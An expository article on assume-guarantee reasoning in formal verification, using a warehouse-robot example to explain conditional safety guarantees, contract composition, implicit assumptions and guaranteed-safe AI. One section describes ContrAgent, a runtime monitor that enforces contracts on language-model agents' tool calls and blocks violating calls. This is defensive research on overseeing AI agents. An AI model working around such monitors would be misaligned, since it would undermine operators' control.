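# Assume-guarantee reasoning and the explicit assumptions of safety guarantees

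## What a conditional safety guarantee says

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a method from computer science for proving that a system made of several parts behaves correctly. For each part, an engineer writes down an assumption, which is what the part needs from its surroundings, and a guarantee, which is what the part delivers when the assumption holds. The pair is called an assume-guarantee contract. The method belongs to formal verification, which uses mathematical proof, usually with the help of software, to establish that a design has some property in every case, not only the tested ones.

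Such a proof is always conditional. It establishes that the system stays within its safety limits if certain assumptions about the environment, the hardware and the people are true. Anyone who wants to rely on the result needs to know what those assumptions are and whether they hold in practice.

### The robot and its proof

For example, a robot cart might carry goods along warehouse aisles where people also work. Its designers want it never to touch a person while it is moving. This requirement is a *safety specification*, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable. To prove anything about the cart, the designers also need a *model*, a mathematical description of the cart and its surroundings (AI researchers often say *world model*). School mechanics is enough for this example. In the model, the cart travels in a straight line at constant speed until the brakes act, and then slows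 down at a constant rate.

The designers write down four assumptions:

- the robot moves at 2 m/s or less;
- its sensor detects any obstacle 2.0 m ahead;
- it begins to brake within 0.25 s of detection;
- once braking, it decelerates at 2 m/s² or more.

In the 0.25 s before the brakes act, the robot covers at most 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 m. Braking from speed v at a constant rate a takes a distance of v²/2a, which here is 4/4 = 1.0 m. So the robot stops within 1.5 m of the point where it detected the obstacle, with 0.5 m to spare.

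Each assumption is a bound, and the calculation uses the worst value that each bound allows. A slower robot, a quicker reaction or a harder brake only shortens the stopping distance. The two steps therefore cover every combination of speeds, delays and braking rates that the list permits, which no series of test runs could do. Proofs about real systems are much longer, and engineers often leave them to software, such as a theorem prover or a reachability analysis, which computes all the states that a model can reach. These proofs also have assumptions and a guarantee. An *assumption* is a condition that the argument relies on and that can be true or false of the world. A *guarantee* is a property that a system is claimed to have whenever the stated assumptions hold.

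### Abstract and operational guarantees

The calculation is about a model, not any particular robot. Suppose one cart in the fleet has worn brakes and can decelerate at only 1.2 m/s². It needs about 2.2 m to stop from full speed, so it can hit somebody standing 2.0 m away. The calculation is still correct, because the worn cart doesn't fit the model.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give this gap an exact form. They study cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and moves physical things, and they separate two kinds of guarantee. An *abstract guarantee*, written Ĝ, is a property of a model m together with some offline artifacts x, meaning the material that went into the design, such as a training dataset or a calibration log. An *operational guarantee*, G, is a falsifiable statement about a real system w in the conditions e that it meets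 in use: the lighting, the weather, the delays on the network, the behaviour of the people nearby. An assumption A is a condition on all four together, u = (w, e, m, x). Their formula then reads:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". The formula means that if the model has the property, and the assumption is true of this model, this machine and these conditions, then the machine also has the property. For the warehouse, Ĝ is the result of the two-step calculation, and G is the claim that a given cart, on a given shift, touches nobody while it moves. Li and colleagues describe the assumption as a "bridge" between the two.

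Their own example comes from machine learning. A program that monitors a robot can predict whether the robot is about to enter an unsafe state, and a statistical technique called conformal prediction can put an error bound on that prediction, using earlier cases for calibration. The bound depends on "no distribution shift", meaning that what the robot observes in operation must follow the same probability distribution as the training and calibration data. This assumption involves the machine, its surroundings, the model and the dataset, so analyzing the model alone cannot show that it holds. A statistical test on data from operation can show that it is false.

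The formula's arrow runs only from A to G, so when A is false, nothing follows about G. The cart with worn brakes may run for months without touching anyone because nobody happens to step in front of it. Li and colleagues call an assumption a necessary condition for a guarantee to hold. This is best read as "necessary for the argument", because the formula, once proved, makes the assumption sufficient for the guarantee and leaves open whether the system could be safe without it. A failed assumption removes the reason to believe the system is safe, but finding out whether it is actually unsafe requires examining the system.

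Safety guarantees based on tests are conditional, just as those based on proofs are. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. We can conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles, as long as it keeps driving in similar conditions. But human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them, and the estimate may then no longer apply.

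### Domain knowledge, specification and requirement

In the 1990s, the software engineers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson had reached much the same point by asking what it means for a computer program to solve a problem that lies outside the computer, rather than when a proof about a model applies to the world. Their 1997 paper, "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", is the source of the definitions in *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo glossary for students. The *machine* is the computer system to be built, and the *environment* is the part of the real world that matters to the project. Statements about the environment fall into two grammatical moods. Indicative statements describe the environment as it would be without the machine or in spite of it, and optative statements describe it as people would like it to be because of the machine.

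From this come three terms. *Domain knowledge* is indicative: for example, that a loaded cart on dry concrete can slow down at 2 m/s². A *requirement* is optative and expresses what the customer wants, in this case that the moving cart touches nobody. A *specification* is optative too, but the machine can carry it out directly: send the brake signal within so many milliseconds of a certain sensor reading. The three belong together in an entailment:

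domain knowledge, specification ⊢ requirement

The symbol ⊢ means that the statements on its left together entail what is on its right. The robot's controller can only read a sensor and send a signal. Whether that signal keeps the robot from touching people depends on the brakes, the floor and the people. Zave has since put the paper's lesson strongly, saying that for requirements the environment "is the only thing".

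"Specification" means different things in the two literatures. Zave and Jackson use it for an instruction to the machine. In the AI literature, a *safety specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable, which corresponds to what Zave and Jackson call a requirement.

A correct deduction can still give the wrong result if one of its assumptions is false. *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde's review of Jackson's work, gives the example of an automatic handbrake that must release when, and only when, the driver wants to start. The controller cannot observe what the driver wants, but it can read a variable that tracks engine speed. So the designers assume that the engine speeds up exactly when somebody presses the accelerator, and that people press the accelerator exactly when they want to drive off. Given these assumptions, and a working sensor and actuator, the instruction "release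 the brake when the engine speeds up" entails the requirement. But when the air conditioner starts on a hot day, the engine speeds up to drive it, and the handbrake releases although nobody has pressed the accelerator.

Van Lamsweerde also cites Jackson's discussion of the Airbus A320's braking logic, which relied on the premise that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving along the runway. On a wet runway, the tyres can ride up on a film of water, so the aircraft moves while the wheels do not turn. Van Lamsweerde suggests that this may have caused a serious incident during a landing in the rain at Warsaw.

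His version of the entailment also requires the premises to be consistent with one another, because contradictory premises entail anything, including the safety of any machine. Suppose the robot's assumptions included both that the cart decelerates at 2 m/s² or more and that the floor limits its braking to 1 m/s². A theorem prover would accept a proof that the cart never touches anyone, but the guarantee would be *vacuous* because no warehouse could meet both conditions. Li and colleagues rule out some of these cases by requiring each assumption to be satisfiable as well as falsifiable. Two assumptions that are each satisfiable can still contradict each other, so somebody has to check the list as a whole.

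### Guaranteed-safe AI

The same structure underlies a current proposal for making advanced AI systems safe. Dalrymple and colleagues call for *guaranteed safe AI*, meaning systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it. A safety specification describes which of those effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that anyone can audit. The verifier establishes that the system meets the specification *relative to the world model*, so the result is an abstract guarantee in the sense above. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore ask that the world model cover every future effect that bears on the specification. One objection is that no model of so complicated a world could be accurate enough. They answer that every strategy for safe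 AI rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Whether that answer is good enough is disputed. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the idea through *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme that set out to demonstrate such guarantees in physical systems and has since shifted its focus to verification tools and cybersecurity. In the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, its director, Ammann, expects that as AI agents take over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully.

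### The premise nobody listed

An auditor would find no fault with the robot's four assumptions, since each concerns a quantity that a technician can measure. Suppose a technician measures all four quantities on every cart every morning, and the assumptions hold all day.

Now someone walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, a brisk pace. The robot detects the person at 2.0 m, as assumed, and needs 1.25 s to stop, of which 0.25 s is reaction time and 1.0 s is braking. In that time the robot would travel 1.5 m and the person 2.0 m, so they would have to start more than 3.5 m apart to avoid a collision. Instead they collide about 0.6 s after detection, while the robot is still moving at about 1.3 m/s.

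The proof works only because the person in the model stands still, a premise missing from the list of assumptions. The designers introduced it in the last step, when they compared the robot's stopping distance with its distance to the obstacle. That comparison ignores any movement by the obstacle, which has a position in the model but no speed. A condition like this, which is part of the model or its definitions but not on the stated list, is an *implicit assumption*.

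In Li and colleagues' terms, the abstract guarantee holds and all four listed assumptions are true, yet the operational guarantee is false. The formula still holds, because it requires an A strong enough to extend the result from the model to the warehouse, and the four listed assumptions are not strong enough. Zave and Jackson would look for missing domain knowledge, in this case about how people move. By the standard of guaranteed-safe AI, the world model omits something relevant to the specification.

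Attaching a probability to the model would not have helped much either. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that a world model include its own uncertainty. In their simple case, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification over n steps will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and n is a thousand, the guaranteed probability is only about 37%, so even a small doubt about the model can greatly weaken a guarantee. But someone has to choose ε, and designers who never considered that people walk would have chosen a value close to zero, even though the model is wrong many times an hour in a busy aisle.

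The problem is easy to fix once someone has noticed the premise. The designers can fit a sensor that sees more than 3.5 m ahead, or keep the present one and limit the robot to about 1.18 m/s. At that speed, the robot and a person walking toward it at 1.6 m/s together cover just under 2.0 m before the robot stops. Either fix adds a fifth assumption to the list, that nobody approaches a moving robot at more than 1.6 m/s. This is far weaker than assuming that everybody stands still, and people in a warehouse might be able to meet it. It still rules out running, which the warehouse manager has to prevent because the robot cannot.

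## Assume-guarantee contracts and how they combine

The stopping calculation treats the warehouse robot as a single object, but a real robot's sensor and brakes may come from different companies that know little about each other's products. The sensor company cannot prove that the robot stops, only something about its sensor, under assumptions about where the sensor will be used. Whoever builds the robot then has to combine that proof with the one for the brakes.

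### From programs to supply chains

In the late 1960s, Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare showed how to describe a program by two conditions. If the *precondition* is true when the program starts, the *postcondition* is true when it ends. This works for a program that runs alone and then stops. Programs that run side by side and keep exchanging data are harder to describe, because each is part of the others' environment. Misra and Chandy (1981), in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, adapted the idea to processes that communicate only through messages, and specified each process by a similar pair of assertions. In 1983, Cliff Jones published rules for programs that share memory. His *rely* condition specifies how much interference from other programs an operation tolerates, and his *guarantee* condition limits the interference the operation causes. Amir Pnueli's 1985 proof rule also covered guarantees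 that something will eventually happen. Abadi and Lamport (1993), in *Composing Specifications*, then worked out when such proofs can be combined, whatever language the specifications are in.

Car and aircraft engineers took up the idea in the 2000s because they buy subsystems from many suppliers and often discover only at final assembly that the parts do not fit. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) proposed a general mathematical model of contracts as part of SPEEDS, a European research project. By 2018 there were many competing versions, for which Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018) set out a common theory in *Contracts for System Design*. They blame much of the repeated rework between manufacturers and suppliers on incomplete descriptions of the conditions of use, such as missing failure rates. They think contracts probably help most at the very start of a project, when people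 write the requirements, because that is when they have to state their assumptions.

### The basic proof rule

Suppose component M₁ guarantees G under assumption A, and component M₂ guarantees P under assumption G. Then the two components together guarantee P under A. In the usual notation, where ∥ means "running together with":

⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨G⟩ and ⟨G⟩ M₂ ⟨P⟩ imply ⟨A⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩

The proof treats components and properties as sets of *behaviours*. A behaviour records the value of every relevant quantity at every moment of one possible run. A component is the set of behaviours it allows, and a property is the set of behaviours that have it. Two components running together allow only the behaviours in the intersection of their sets. Any behaviour of the combined system in which A is true belongs to both M₁ and A, so by the first premise it belongs to G. It also belongs to M₂, so by the second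 premise it belongs to P.

G appears in both premises but not in the conclusion. M₂ assumes G and M₁ guarantees it, so the environment no longer has to. In contract theory, G is a *discharged assumption*.

Contracts make it possible to analyze the two components separately. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Dardik and Kang, 2025) gives some evidence of how much work this can save. A standard way to prove a system safe is to find an *inductive invariant*, a formula that is true at the start, that no step of the system can make false, and that implies safety. For a large system, the formula becomes very complicated because it has to stay true through every step of every component. Dardik and Kang gave each component a contract and looked for a local invariant that only has to stay true through that component's own steps. Together, the local invariants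 form an invariant for the whole system. Dardik and Kang applied the method to an industrial protocol at the database company MongoDB. They say no existing automatic technique can handle this protocol, and their own method handled it only semi-automatically, with people doing part of the work.

The rule does not quite fit the robot, because its brakes need grip on the floor as well as a timely report from the sensor, and no sensor can provide grip. A more general method has to keep track of the assumptions that other components do not guarantee.

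### Contracts as pairs of sets

Incer Romeo (2022), in *The Algebra of Contracts*, defines a contract as a pair C = (A, G), where A and G are both sets of behaviours. An environment is legal if all its behaviours lie in A. A component M implements the contract if it delivers G in every legal environment:

M ∩ A ⊆ G

A component need not meet its guarantee when its assumption is false, so the condition is equivalent to M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is the set of behaviours that violate the assumption. Replacing G by G ∪ ¬A does not change the legal environments or the correct components, and the resulting contract is called *saturated*. If a sensor's contract guarantees timely reports in good light, the saturated guarantee is "the report is timely, or the light is too poor". Saturation makes the later formulas much simpler, since a component implements a saturated contract exactly when M ⊆ G.

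A contract is *consistent* if some component can implement it and *compatible* if some environment is legal for it. A saturated contract is consistent when G is not empty and compatible when A is not empty. The contract for the earlier cart is incompatible because its braking assumptions contradict each other, which leaves A empty. ¬A then contains everything, so any component implements the contract, including a cart with no brakes. Software can check for such vacuous guarantees.

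Although the saturated guarantee already includes the assumption, Cimatti and Tonetta (2014) argue in *Contracts-refinement proof system for component-based embedded systems* that a contract must have two distinct properties, one for the component and one for its environment. If the contract were only the implication "if A, then G", it would still be true when an engineer installed the sensor in a dark warehouse. Stating A as a separate property makes that installation an error. Their tool, OCRA, generates the proofs a design needs to show that the parts deliver the system's guarantee and that every part gets what it assumes. They tried it on an aircraft wheel-braking system that has to act within 10 time units of the brake signal. The system's contract assumes that two redundant pedal signals always agree and that there is never more than one fault. Using OCRA, they found inaccuracies in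 an earlier formalization of the same example.

Stating an assumption of this kind does not make the environment satisfy it. Abadi and Lamport give the example of a keyboard that works properly only if nobody presses two keys at once. The designers can write that condition into the contract, but the keyboard cannot stop a user from pressing two keys together.

### Replacing one part with another

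Contract theory also gives an exact rule for substitution. A contract C *refines* a contract C′ if every legal environment of C′ is legal for C and every correct implementation of C is a correct implementation of C′. For saturated contracts:

A′ ⊆ A and G ⊆ G′

A larger A means the component works in more environments, and a smaller G means its guarantee is stronger, because the guarantee allows fewer behaviours. A replacement component may therefore assume less and guarantee more, but it may not assume more or guarantee less.

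Suppose the robot's present sensor needs ordinary warehouse lighting and reports obstacles within 0.15 s. A sensor that reports within 0.10 s and also works in half-light can take its place without any new analysis of the cart. A sensor that reports within 0.05 s but needs brighter light cannot, although it has the better number on its datasheet. The cart may enter an aisle that is bright enough for the old sensor and too dark for the new one. (Whether a written contract would have prevented the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which reused software from Ariane 4, is still a matter of debate.)

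### Deriving the joint contract

Let C₁ = (A₁, G₁) and C₂ = (A₂, G₂) be saturated contracts for two components. Following Abadi and Lamport's principle, Incer Romeo places two conditions on a contract (A, G) for the pair. First, any implementations of C₁ and C₂ must together implement (A, G). Second, in any environment legal for the pair, each component combined with that environment must be a legal environment for the other. Many contracts meet these conditions, and we want the strongest one, which has the strongest guarantee and the weakest assumptions.

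The combined contract's guarantee is G = G₁ ∩ G₂. The most permissive component that implements C₁ is G₁ itself, and the most permissive one that implements C₂ is G₂. Together they allow exactly the behaviours in G₁ ∩ G₂, so they could violate any stronger guarantee.

For the assumption, take an environment E. Together with the first component it must satisfy what the second component assumes, so E ∩ G₁ ⊆ A₂. This is the same as E ⊆ A₂ ∪ ¬G₁. Swapping the components gives E ⊆ A₁ ∪ ¬G₂. The largest set that meets both conditions is their intersection:

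A = (A₂ ∪ ¬G₁) ∩ (A₁ ∪ ¬G₂)

Because the contracts are saturated, every behaviour outside G₁ lies in A₁, and every behaviour outside G₂ lies in A₂. Multiplying out the brackets then leaves the standard formula:

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The joint assumption is the intersection of the two separate assumptions, enlarged by all behaviours that violate the joint guarantee. The environment doesn't have to rule out these behaviours, because they can occur only if a component breaks its own contract, which correct components never do. Without the enlargement, the environment would be responsible for everything that either component assumes, including what the components supply to each other.

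### The robot in two parts

The sensor's contract assumes enough light and guarantees that the sensor reports any obstacle within 0.15 s of the obstacle coming within 2.0 m. The brake unit's contract assumes a report within 0.15 s and enough grip to slow down at 2 m/s², and guarantees that the cart stops within 1.5 m of where it was when the obstacle came into range. The brake unit includes a limiter that keeps the cart at 2 m/s or less, and the unit needs at most 0.10 s to apply the brakes. Adding the 0.15 s for the report gives the 0.25 s used in the original calculation.

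Write L for the behaviours with enough light, R for those with a timely report, K for those with enough grip, and T for those in which the cart stops within 1.5 m. In saturated form, the sensor's contract is (L, R ∪ ¬L) and the brake unit's is (R ∩ K, T ∪ ¬(R ∩ K)). The formula gives the joint assumption as

(L ∩ R ∩ K) ∪ (L ∩ ¬R) ∪ (R ∩ K ∩ ¬T)

The enlargement introduces both L ∩ ¬R, the set of runs in which the sensor has enough light but still reports late, and R ∩ K ∩ ¬T, the set in which the brakes get everything they need but the cart still fails to stop.

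Any run with enough light and enough grip satisfies the joint assumption, because it lies in L ∩ R ∩ K if the report is timely and in L ∩ ¬R if the report is late. The joint guarantee then ensures that light gives a timely report, and that a timely report with grip gives a stop within 1.5 m.

| | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | enough light | report within 0.15 s |
| Brake unit | report within 0.15 s; enough grip | stop within 1.5 m |
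| Whole cart | enough light; enough grip | stop within 1.5 m |

The sensor discharges the brake unit's assumption about the report. The assumptions about light and grip are *residual assumptions*, which no part of the cart discharges, so the warehouse has to satisfy them. Without the enlargement in the formula, the warehouse manager would also be responsible for the sensor's reaction time.

The calculation also works in reverse. If a company has the brake unit and knows what the whole cart must do, an operation called the *quotient* gives the least demanding contract for the missing part. Here, that part must report within 0.15 s whenever there is enough light and grip. This requirement is slightly weaker than the sensor's guarantee, because a timely report would not ensure the stop on a slippery floor.

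### When two components rely on each other

In the robot, the brakes rely on the sensor, but not the reverse. Often two components rely on each other. Suppose the sensor reports on time only while the cart stays at or below 2 m/s, because its images blur at higher speeds, and the speed controller keeps the cart within that limit only while reports arrive on time. Each component's guarantee discharges the other's assumption. Concluding from this that the speed limit and the timely reports both hold, with no assumption left over, looks circular.

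Whether the conclusion is valid depends on the kind of property. A *safety property* holds if something bad never happens, and a *liveness property* holds if something good eventually happens. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) shows the difference with two processes that share the variables c and d, both initially 0. One process repeatedly copies d into c, and the other repeatedly copies c into d.

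In the "always 0" case, the first process guarantees that c is always 0, assuming that d is always 0, and the second guarantees the reverse. If either variable ever changed, there would be a first change. Until then both variables were 0, so both assumptions held, and whichever process made the change broke its contract. Correct processes never do that, so neither variable ever changes. This is induction over time: if both variables have been 0 so far, they stay 0 for one more step.

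The induction fails if "eventually 1" replaces "always 0" in both contracts. The first process then guarantees that c will eventually be 1, assuming that d will eventually be 1, and the second guarantees that d will eventually be 1, assuming that c will. Both processes satisfy their contracts, but each keeps copying the other's 0 forever, so neither variable ever becomes 1. Induction needs a first moment at which a process breaks its guarantee, and here there is none, because at every moment the process could still set its variable to 1 later.

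Even for safety properties, the induction depends on how "guarantees" is defined. Abadi and Lamport first wrote specifications as the implication "if E, then M", where E is the assumption and M the guarantee. They later noticed that this lets a component break its guarantee first, as long as the environment breaks the assumption afterwards. They therefore required the guarantee to stay true at least one step longer than the assumption. This also rules out the case in which both components fail at the same instant and each still meets its specification because the other's failure broke its assumption.

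The set formulas of the previous sections avoid this mistake, but they don't reach the conclusion either. For the two copying processes, they give the joint guarantee that either both promises hold or neither does, under the assumption that the environment ensures at least one holds. This is correct for both "always 0" and "eventually 1". Dropping the assumption in the "always 0" case requires the argument about time.

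Designers cannot do without liveness, since a cart that never moves satisfies every safety property but delivers no goods. There are several ways around the problem. At the crossing, giving one cart priority would be enough. Abadi and Lamport's 1993 composition rule allows liveness in the guarantees but requires the assumptions about the environment to be safety properties. Tsay gives later rules that also permit liveness assumptions. Misra, Chandy and Smith (1982), in *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples*, prove safety by induction on the number of messages and liveness with techniques like those used to prove that a program terminates. A sound rule may still be too weak. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* presents simple systems with true properties, most of them liveness properties, that cannot be proved with several established rules. So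 when a compositional proof fails, the system may still be correct.

### Software that computes with contracts

For a cart with two parts, the joint contract takes a few lines of algebra. With dozens of parts, the formulas contain many internal quantities, such as the timing of the sensor's report, that the customer neither sees nor controls. Removing them is the hard part of automating the algebra. For the joint assumption, the software has to find a condition on the outside quantities that is sufficient whatever values the internal ones take. For the joint guarantee, it looks for a statement about the outside quantities that follows from the parts' guarantees. In the robot's case, removing the report from the joint assumption leaves only "enough light and enough grip".

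Pacti, an open-source platform, does this automatically for contracts in propositional logic, which combines true-or-false statements, and in linear arithmetic, which covers inequalities such as "the delay is at most 0.15 s". Neither can express "always" or "eventually". *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) extends Pacti to GR(1), a format in which a contract lists what is true at the start, what is always true, and what keeps happening. Removing a variable exactly can produce a formula that no longer fits this format, so the extension computes a safe approximation instead. The computed assumption may be stricter than necessary and the computed guarantee may be weaker than it could be, but the parts can always deliver what the resulting contract guarantees.

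Narter and colleagues' main example is an emergency-braking system with three components: a supervisor that chooses between moving, slowing and stopping, the vehicle's response, and a predictor of the remaining distance. The vehicle assumes that the supervisor will repeatedly command motion, and the supervisor guarantees this as long as the road keeps clearing. An earlier study of a similar system assumed that urgent hazards always end eventually, and that milder warnings do too. Both assumptions can hold while hazards and warnings alternate forever, in which case the car never moves. Narter and colleagues instead assume that the road is repeatedly free of both at the same time.

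It is less clear how far the method scales, because a three-component example gives little evidence of how it would perform on a whole aircraft. In tests on artificial families of contracts, running time depended mainly on the number of variables the software had to remove and the number of "again and again" conditions. An exact method based on automata was faster when there were few such conditions or many variables to remove, and the approximate method was faster otherwise.

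Usually nobody can prove a useful contract for a component that contains machine learning. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that accepts three kinds of evidence for a contract: a formal proof, a probability bound from simulated tests, or an outside assumption such as a manufacturer's specification. The tool uses Pacti to help combine the evidence and records what each conclusion depends on.

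In one example, a car measures the distance to the car in front with a radar, a laser and a learned camera system, and uses the median of the three readings. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is accurate too, whatever the camera reports. The engineers can prove this and use their simulated tests for narrow vehicles and bad weather. Vin and colleagues tried the approach on a simplified braking system and a drone, and report stronger guarantees than they got from testing each system as a whole with the same amount of computation. However, the test results apply only to the simulated environment, and the proof assumes that the manufacturers' guarantees are true.

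### Contracts for language-model agents

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies contracts to AI agents, meaning language models that act by calling tools such as a payment service or a command line. Its system, ContrAgent, treats the sequence of tool calls as the agent's behaviour. In one example, the contract for an agent that handles refunds assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorization information and guarantees that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit.

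Unlike the uses of contracts above, ContrAgent enforces a contract without proving that the language model implements it. It turns each contract into a small automaton that checks every proposed call before it takes effect and blocks the call if it would permanently violate the guarantee. It also blocks calls once an observed event has permanently violated the assumption. It records the two cases separately, so an operator can tell whether the agent misbehaved or the service around it failed. If neither violation has occurred, the contract stays active, although the agent may still have a duty to carry out before the session ends.

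On four benchmarks, Xiao and colleagues found ContrAgent competitive with language-model judges and other guardrails, and its checks were orders of magnitude faster. It always gives the same verdict on the same sequence of calls, whereas a language-model judge can vary. ContrAgent checks each contract for consistency and compatibility and searches its library for conflicts, but it does not yet compose the contracts of several agents, which is the part of contract theory that matters most for large systems. Xiao and colleagues call their formulation only a first step towards this. An automaton also can check only what its predicates test. For example, it can check that a refund stays below the limit that the policy service returned, but not that the service returned the right limit.

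### Where the algebra stops

Contract composition tracks exactly which assumptions the components have discharged and which remain, whether or not those assumptions are true. Other methods can compute the weakest assumption under which a component delivers its guarantee, but someone still has to find out whether that assumption is true.

The algebra also cannot add a quantity that the model leaves out. Incer Romeo points out that engineers write contracts only after they have decided how to model the components. If obstacles have no speed in the model, no contract can include how fast people walk, so composing the contracts does not prevent the collision described earlier.

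Even the listed assumptions can stop being true after the calculation, sometimes because of the system itself. For example, a cart that drips oil will slowly reduce the grip in its own aisle, while its contract still lists "enough grip" as an assumption.

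## Kinds of assumptions and where they go unstated

If a dripping cart makes its aisle slippery, a cleaner can make "enough grip" true again. Nobody can do the same for the assumption that school mechanics describes the cart's motion well enough, which the designers can only test. A list of assumptions is therefore more useful if each entry records what it is about and who, if anyone, can make it true. For the warehouse robot, part of the list might look like this:

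| Subject | Example | Who can make it true |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | the floor has enough grip | the warehouse manager |
| Hardware | the brakes slow the cart at 2 m/s² or more | the manufacturer and the mechanic |
| Other software | the operating system passes on the sensor's report in time | its developers |
| Human behaviour | nobody approaches a moving cart at more than 1.6 m/s | the manager, in part |
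| Adversary | nobody sends the brakes a forged report | only the would-be attacker |
| Initial state | nobody is within 2 m when the cart sets off | whoever starts the cart |
| Fidelity of the model | the formula for stopping distance fits the real cart | nobody |

### Enforce, defend or test

Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, a paper about proofs for secure software, sort assumptions only by who controls what is assumed. *Deployment conditions* concern how the operator sets up and runs the system. *Expectations about attackers* concern what an attacker can see and do. *Domain hypotheses* are supposed facts about the world that neither the operator nor the attacker controls, for example that hardware performs to its specification. Murray and van Oorschot do not prescribe how to treat each class, but the treatment depends largely on who has control.

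An operator can enforce a deployment condition. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs. The proof that seL4 stops information from leaking between isolated programs requires the operator to switch off device interrupts, the signals that hardware such as a keyboard or network card sends when it needs the processor to respond. Once they are off, the assumption is true, so there is no need to estimate its likelihood. However, software must then repeatedly check each device for new data. An operator who cannot accept that cannot rely on the theorem as stated, even if a weaker version without the condition would have been enough. Murray and van Oorschot suggest the term "dangling proof" for a proof whose assumptions no deployed system meets.

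An operator can't enforce an expectation about attackers. Testing it works badly too, because a month without forged messages is weak evidence that nobody will forge one tomorrow. The operator needs a defence that still works if the expectation is wrong, such as a bumper that cuts the cart's motor on contact. Expectations about attackers also create what Murray and van Oorschot call a moral hazard, because a designer can make a proof succeed by assuming a weaker attacker.

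The remaining way to handle a domain hypothesis is to test it over as much of the range of use as possible and leave a margin for error.

The same assumption can belong to different classes in different places. "Nobody approaches at more than 1.6 m/s" is roughly a deployment condition in a warehouse closed to the public, where the manager can forbid running. In a railway station it is a domain hypothesis, and probably a false one. An assumption can also change class when somebody learns to exploit it. It looked like a fact about hardware that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it, until researchers used the row-hammer attack to show that a program can flip bits in memory it never writes to. Tests under ordinary workloads provide little evidence about what happens when a program is written to cause the fault.

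Sorting helps only with written assumptions, and many assumptions appear only as gaps in a model. Murray and van Oorschot discuss a proof by Khakpour and colleagues that one isolated program on an ARM processor cannot learn anything from another program's instructions. The model includes registers, memory and a few other pieces of processor state, but no clock. The proof therefore applies only to attackers who cannot measure time, and a reader has to infer this limit from what some 7,000 lines of definitions leave out.

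In the paper on their information-flow proof, the seL4 team warned that the proof might miss a leak through processor state that the kernel never reads. Within a month of their writing this, their colleague Anna Lyons found such a leak on the processor for which they had verified the kernel.

### A survey of stated assumptions

Li and colleagues made the largest count of the assumptions and guarantees that researchers write down. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on cyber-physical systems published between 2014 and 2024. Of these papers, 43 were on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance, which means checking a system while it runs.

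They used grounded theory, a method from the social sciences in which researchers build their categories from the material instead of fixing them in advance. They first marked every passage that stated a guarantee, an assumption behind it or the consequence of a violation, looking for phrases such as "provided that" as well as the word "assume". They dropped unfalsifiable assumptions, such as "the environment behaves reasonably". They then developed 14 labels for the assumptions, revised them until they fitted every case, and sorted them into four categories. Two coders checked a sample of 10–20% for consistency. An assumption could carry several labels, so the shares below are out of the 637 times a label was applied, not the 423 assumptions.

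| Category | What it covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | how the model simplifies the system, how well it fits, properties of neural networks | 53.8% |
| External constraints | surroundings, people, faults and attacks, fixed tools such as simulators | 19.0% |
| Physical | physics, actuators, starting state, timing | 18.7% |
| Interface and estimation | sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Assumptions about how the model simplifies the system make up 35.5% of the total, and assumptions about the model's validity make up another 14.3%. Few assumptions concern neural networks or human behaviour.

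The low figure for sensing and perception is the most worrying, because a robot that fails to see an obstacle will hit it however good its controller is. Perception assumptions were also less common among safety guarantees than among performance guarantees. Li and colleagues suspect that many analyses take accurate sensing for granted. They cite an exception by Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay. Its safety guarantee depends on a limit on lost measurements, such as at most *k* missing in any *m* in a row, which an engineer can check against a log.

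They also found that many safety guarantees hold only if the system starts within a declared set of states. These guarantees are valid, but a reader may assume they hold from any starting state.

Li and colleagues draw four recommendations from the survey:

- Say whether a guarantee depends on the starting state. If it does, report the shape and size of the permitted set and how the result changes with its size.
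- State what the guarantee needs from sensors and perception, such as limits on noise and delay or a minimum detection rate, and show what happens as these conditions tighten or relax.
- Report basic numbers for each neural network, for example its calibration error or a bound on how fast its output can change with its input.
- Name each source of randomness, and keep the luck of data collection apart from the luck of a particular run.

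For the last of these they propose a standard form:

Pr_D [ Pr_Ω [guarantee] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the random process of collecting data and Ω is the randomness in each run. With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of the datasets the designers might have collected would lead to a system that keeps its guarantee in at least 99% of runs. Many papers replace this uncertainty with a fixed bound, which hides how much risk remains.

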